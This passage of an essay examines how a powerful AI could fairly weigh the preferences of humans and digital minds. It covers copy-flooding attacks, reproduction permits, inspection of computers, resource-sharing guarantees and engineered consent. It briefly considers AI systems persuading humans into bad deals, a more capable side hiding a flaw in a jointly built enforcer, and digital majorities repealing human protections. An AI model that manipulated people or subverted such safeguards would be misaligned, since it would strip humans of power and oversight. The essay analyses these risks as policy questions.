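A short list of known people is hard to flood with copies, and the philosophers would need to agree only on what is fair, not on what the future should be like. But someone has to choose the philosophers, and a reader joked that a third, even smaller group could do it. The commenter kodos96 adds that if the philosophers can make exceptions to the rules, they may end up deciding the result. JGWeissman answers that they would judge only fairness, and that people have to trust somebody because a small group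 will build the AI anyway.

That answer is weaker than it sounds, because the choice of weights can decide the outcome. If 55% of people want to settle Mars and 45% don't, counting each opponent one and a quarter times is enough to reverse a majority vote. It would be harder for the philosophers to rig the outcome deliberately if they had to choose the rules before learning what anyone wanted. They would still need to agree on whether copies, children and emulations deserve equal weight, and philosophers disagree about all three.

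In Arbital's proposal, the AI works out what all existing humans would want. It then checks whether the small group of people who contributed to the project, each weighted by how much they contributed, would find the result too horrible to allow. They can accept or reject the result but can't edit it. If they reject it, the AI repeats the calculation without anyone who, given unchecked power, would ignore what other people want. If the contributors reject the new result too, the AI shuts down.

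This would probably stop Dr. Evil from winning by copying himself. The copies wouldn't increase his total contribution to the project, and the second calculation would exclude them all because each would gladly rule the world without consulting anyone. But he could instead steal a scan of a kind but dogmatic person and make a trillion copies of it. The second calculation wouldn't exclude those copies, and they would still have 99.2% of the weight. The contributors could reject that result too, but then the AI would shut down, which would suit Dr. Evil almost as well as winning.

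## Restricting creation and guaranteeing existing people a share

A cutoff date protects people alive today by giving no weight to minds created later. Two other remedies let every constituent keep equal weight. One limits who may create new constituents. The other lets the majority decide most things, however large it grows, but guarantees existing people a share that the majority can't take away.

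### Permits, bonds and endowments

Bostrom and colleagues consider a right to unlimited reproduction "hardly defensible" for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom defend limits by imagining people who can turn garden debris into babies. At one baby every five minutes, a single parent would have about 105,000 a year. Societies might make would-be parents post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or issue a fixed number of permits. Similar limits could apply to digital minds.

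The example supports limits on how fast anyone may reproduce, but it doesn't justify forbidding a digital couple to raise one child while their human neighbors raise four. It also mainly concerns the cost of supporting the children, and a rule that solves that problem may do little about their votes.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a creator could first set aside enough money for the new mind to live adequately without further help. If a mind running at human speed costs $1,001 a year, the earlier price, and the money earns a 2% return, this endowment would be about $50,000. Matching the votes of 8 billion people would cost $400 trillion, but a billionaire could still fund enough minds to cast 20,000 votes. A bond is a weaker deterrent, because the creator might get it back once the new minds can support themselves.

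Bostrom and colleagues would also allow some offspring without an endowment, provided the population grew no faster than the economy. This would keep average wealth from falling but not protect existing people's weight. They cite Hanson's estimate that an economy of emulated workers might double every year or every month. If it doubled monthly, the rule would let the population grow 1,024-fold in ten months, leaving the original people with about 0.1% of the weight.

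A fixed quota protects existing people better. If a government issues 80 million permits a year in a world of 8 billion people, a faction that got every permit would need a century to match everyone else in number. But an auction would let rich factions buy most of the permits. Giving each person one permit that they can't sell is fairer, although anyone who doesn't want to create a mind would lose influence to those who do. New minds would have to wait for their own permits. Otherwise, the population could double as fast as minds could copy themselves.

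### Rules about which minds to build

Developers could avoid creating digital constituents. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that the Pro-Human AI Declaration, endorsed by a range of political and civil organizations, calls for AI systems "not [to] be designed such that they deserve personhood". This is the least unfair way to keep digital minds' preferences out of an AI's goals, because it excludes nobody who exists. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also want people to ask whether to create artificial persons before anyone does, though they insist that any who do exist are owed respect.

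Anyone who thinks creating happy new lives is good will see a permanent ban as an enormous loss. Developers might also break the ban by accident, because an AI that understands rules, keeps to them under pressure and pursues its own long-term plans might be a valuable worker, and it would have much of what Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think makes a person.

Bostrom and Shulman propose looser standards. They would prevent the creation of minds that are unlikely to have adequately good lives, and they warn against creating a miserable mind even if it would approve of having been created. They would also prefer new minds whose combined preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. Other rules might require that a conscious mind be able to say what it wants, refuse some tasks and ask to leave its situation.

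Of these, only the standard about conflicting preferences does much to protect existing people's influence, and it is the easiest to abuse. A government that wants to settle Mars could license minds that share that goal and reject the others as too extreme. A rule against fixing a mind's opinion on any disputed political question would be fairer, but inspectors would struggle to tell a fixed opinion from one that training merely made likely.

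### Punishing creators and their copies

The threat of prison won't deter Dr. Evil if he expects the AI to end up serving his copies, because he could then pardon himself. Bostrom and Shulman point out that groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal wouldn't fear personal punishment either. They suggest aiming penalties at the group's goal or at whoever created its members.

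Reducing the political power of illegal copies, as Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose, takes away what the creator was trying to gain. But it also penalizes the copies for what their creator did, and China's one-child policy shows how this can go wrong. Millions of people whose parents had broken the rules grew up without household registration, which kept many of them out of school. The government agreed to register them all only in 2015.

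Alexander and colleagues argue that if AI systems are persons, their rights depend on their nature, not on what others find convenient to grant. If political participation is one of those rights, taking it from one person to discourage another's crime is hard to justify. An ordinary democracy could soften the penalty by making it temporary, but that doesn't help if an AI combines preferences only once.

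Licensing could also end badly in two ways. If unlicensed copies can't vote, they may become a disenfranchised majority. If they get full rights as soon as they exist, the government can protect the electorate only by preventing them from existing or keeping them hidden, and it may brutally repress them. Each pirated copy would be a person, and governments have never managed to stop people from copying software.

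The comparison with pirated software exaggerates the problem for minds that are running. A pirated program costs almost nothing to keep, while a billion emulations running at human speed would need $1 trillion worth of computing a year at the prices given earlier. A government that inspected large data centers would probably notice emulations on that scale. Stored copies would be much easier to hide, which is another reason not to count minds that nobody is running.

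### Looking inside private computers

To enforce limits on creating digital minds, someone has to check what people are running on their computers. Bostrom and Shulman say that society must be able to govern any hardware that could house a digital mind, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Besides the effect on voting, they are concerned that an owner could imprison, torture or kill a mind inside a computer without anyone outside knowing.

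Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to do this without destroying privacy. A digital inspector would have full access to a computer, report whether it found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public, so anyone could verify how it works. This is much better than letting officials read everyone's files, though they concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Inspecting the world's computers might also take millions of nearly identical inspectors, all built by governments, and if the inspectors were persons, they would be a large block of voters themselves.

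One country that refused to cooperate could defeat the system if its new minds counted everywhere. Bostrom and colleagues worry that countries with rules protecting digital workers could lose business to countries without them, and limits on creation would come under the same pressure.

### The 99.99% compromise

Under the second remedy, digital minds may greatly outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", minds that get much more well-being from the same resources than any human could.

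| Division of resources | For someone who wants the most total well-being | For an ordinary human |
|---|---|---|
| All to humans | Very poor | Best |
| All to super-beneficiaries | Best | Disastrous |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps 90% as good as the best, or better |

The compromise is attractive as long as nobody knows which side will win. If losing is worth nothing to either side, humans should prefer the compromise if their chance of getting everything is below 90%, and the other side should prefer it unless its chance is above 99.99%. Shulman and Bostrom add that the compromise limits the damage if one moral view turns out to be mistaken. In their later paper, they point out that people who want the most total well-being don't care where or when it occurs, so their share could mostly be in distant galaxies.

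A share of 0.01% is enough only if the economy grows enormously. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. A 0.01% share could do the same only if the economy were 25,000 to 37,500 times that size, which takes about fifteen doublings. That would take fifteen years if the economy doubled every year, but about 500 years if each doubling took 35 years, roughly the past century's pace for output per person.

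*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research, objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain why 0.01% of resources would be 90% as good for humans. Presumably they mean that extra resources matter less to people who already have plenty. But the commentary notes that Bostrom had earlier suggested people might find new, very expensive ways to live much better lives.

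A more serious problem is that many preferences aren't about anyone's standard of living. Someone who wants Mars left untouched gets little from a palace on Earth if the majority settles Mars. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar case for guaranteeing small shares, but only for values that limited resources can satisfy and that few people oppose for reasons other than the resources they use. The guarantee could therefore make humans rich without giving them any power over questions on which they disagree with the majority.

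Bostrom and Shulman also suggest three minimum guarantees, and find the larger ones less plausible. The first would give everyone access to a fantastically good life. The second would give each person a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or 0.0008% in total for 8 billion people. The largest would give existing humans a substantial part of all natural resources and wealth, such as 10%, or a thousand times their share under the compromise.

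Whether this guarantee is unfair to digital minds depends on its size. Shulman and Bostrom worry that if everyone received the same basic income, a huge digital population would push it below what a human needs to survive. The Arb Research commentary replies that avoiding discrimination doesn't require equal payments, since disabled people already receive benefits that others don't. That is a good reason to give humans enough for food and housing, which digital minds don't need, but it can't justify giving humans 10% of the universe.

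### Whether a guarantee would last

A majority that can amend the constitution can abolish the guarantee. If *n* incumbents all vote to keep it and an amendment requires a fraction *q* of the votes, newcomers can repeal it once they number *nq*/(1 − *q*). With 8 billion incumbents, repeal would take 16 billion newcomers if it requires two-thirds of the votes, and 792 billion if it requires 99%. Dr. Evil's trillion copies would exceed both thresholds.

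The majority may also have little reason to keep its promise. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall that for Rawls, people have reason to accept fair terms partly because they are roughly equal in power and need to cooperate. Artificial persons might not need humans. The compromise appeals to both sides while the outcome is uncertain, but afterwards the winner has little reason to share unless it cares about the loser or something forces it to.

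Speed makes this worse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might keep happening at the same rate relative to the speed at which a digital society runs. If a society that has one such upheaval a century starts running a thousand times faster, it would then have one about every five weeks of calendar time.

Humans could also lose their share legally. Rights to own property and make contracts would protect digital minds from abuse and give them less reason to rebel, but would also let them gain power legitimately. Suppose humans start with 10% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's doubles every year. After ten years, humans will have less than 0.02% of the total. So a guarantee must be a share of the growing total rather than a starting sum. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine AI systems that could persuade almost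 anyone to accept almost any deal, so humans shouldn't be free to sell their guaranteed share.

It would be safer to build the guarantee into the AI's goals, as a limit that no later majority can change. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an agreement, such as one protecting minority rights, could be enforced by exact copies of minds committed to enforcing it. Two sides that distrust each other could build such an enforcer together, but the more capable side might hide a flaw in it. If the less capable side can build a good enough enforcer, it could instead do the design and let the other side inspect it. Humans would probably have to do this early, while they still could. The same technology could make a tyranny permanent.

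### Building a majority that agrees

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest making the guarantee last by creating a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to preserve it and would uphold it when designing later generations. These minds, like a faction's surrogates, would be created to settle a political question in favor of the people who made them.

Shulman and Bostrom recognize that this needs a defense. They compare the protected humans to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family, which many people are willing to support at some expense. The harder question is whether it is wrong to engineer the majority's consent. Many people would object to parents who edited an embryo's genes to make their child obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have no neutral option, and that a light preference for respecting humans need not cause inner conflict or interfere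 with the rest of a digital mind's life.

But a mind's agreement is poor evidence that an arrangement is fair if someone built the mind to agree. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that informed consent may not protect an AI whose consent is engineered. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Rawls's requirement that people offering terms must think it reasonable for others to accept them as free equals, "and not as dominated or manipulated". A better test is whether minds without the engineered preference would accept the same terms. Many probably would if humans asked for 0.01%, because they would give up almost nothing. If humans asked for 10%, the designers would be relying much more on the engineered preference to secure agreement.

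The plan also depends on limits on creation, because a single opponent who could copy itself freely would soon outnumber even 80 billion supporters.
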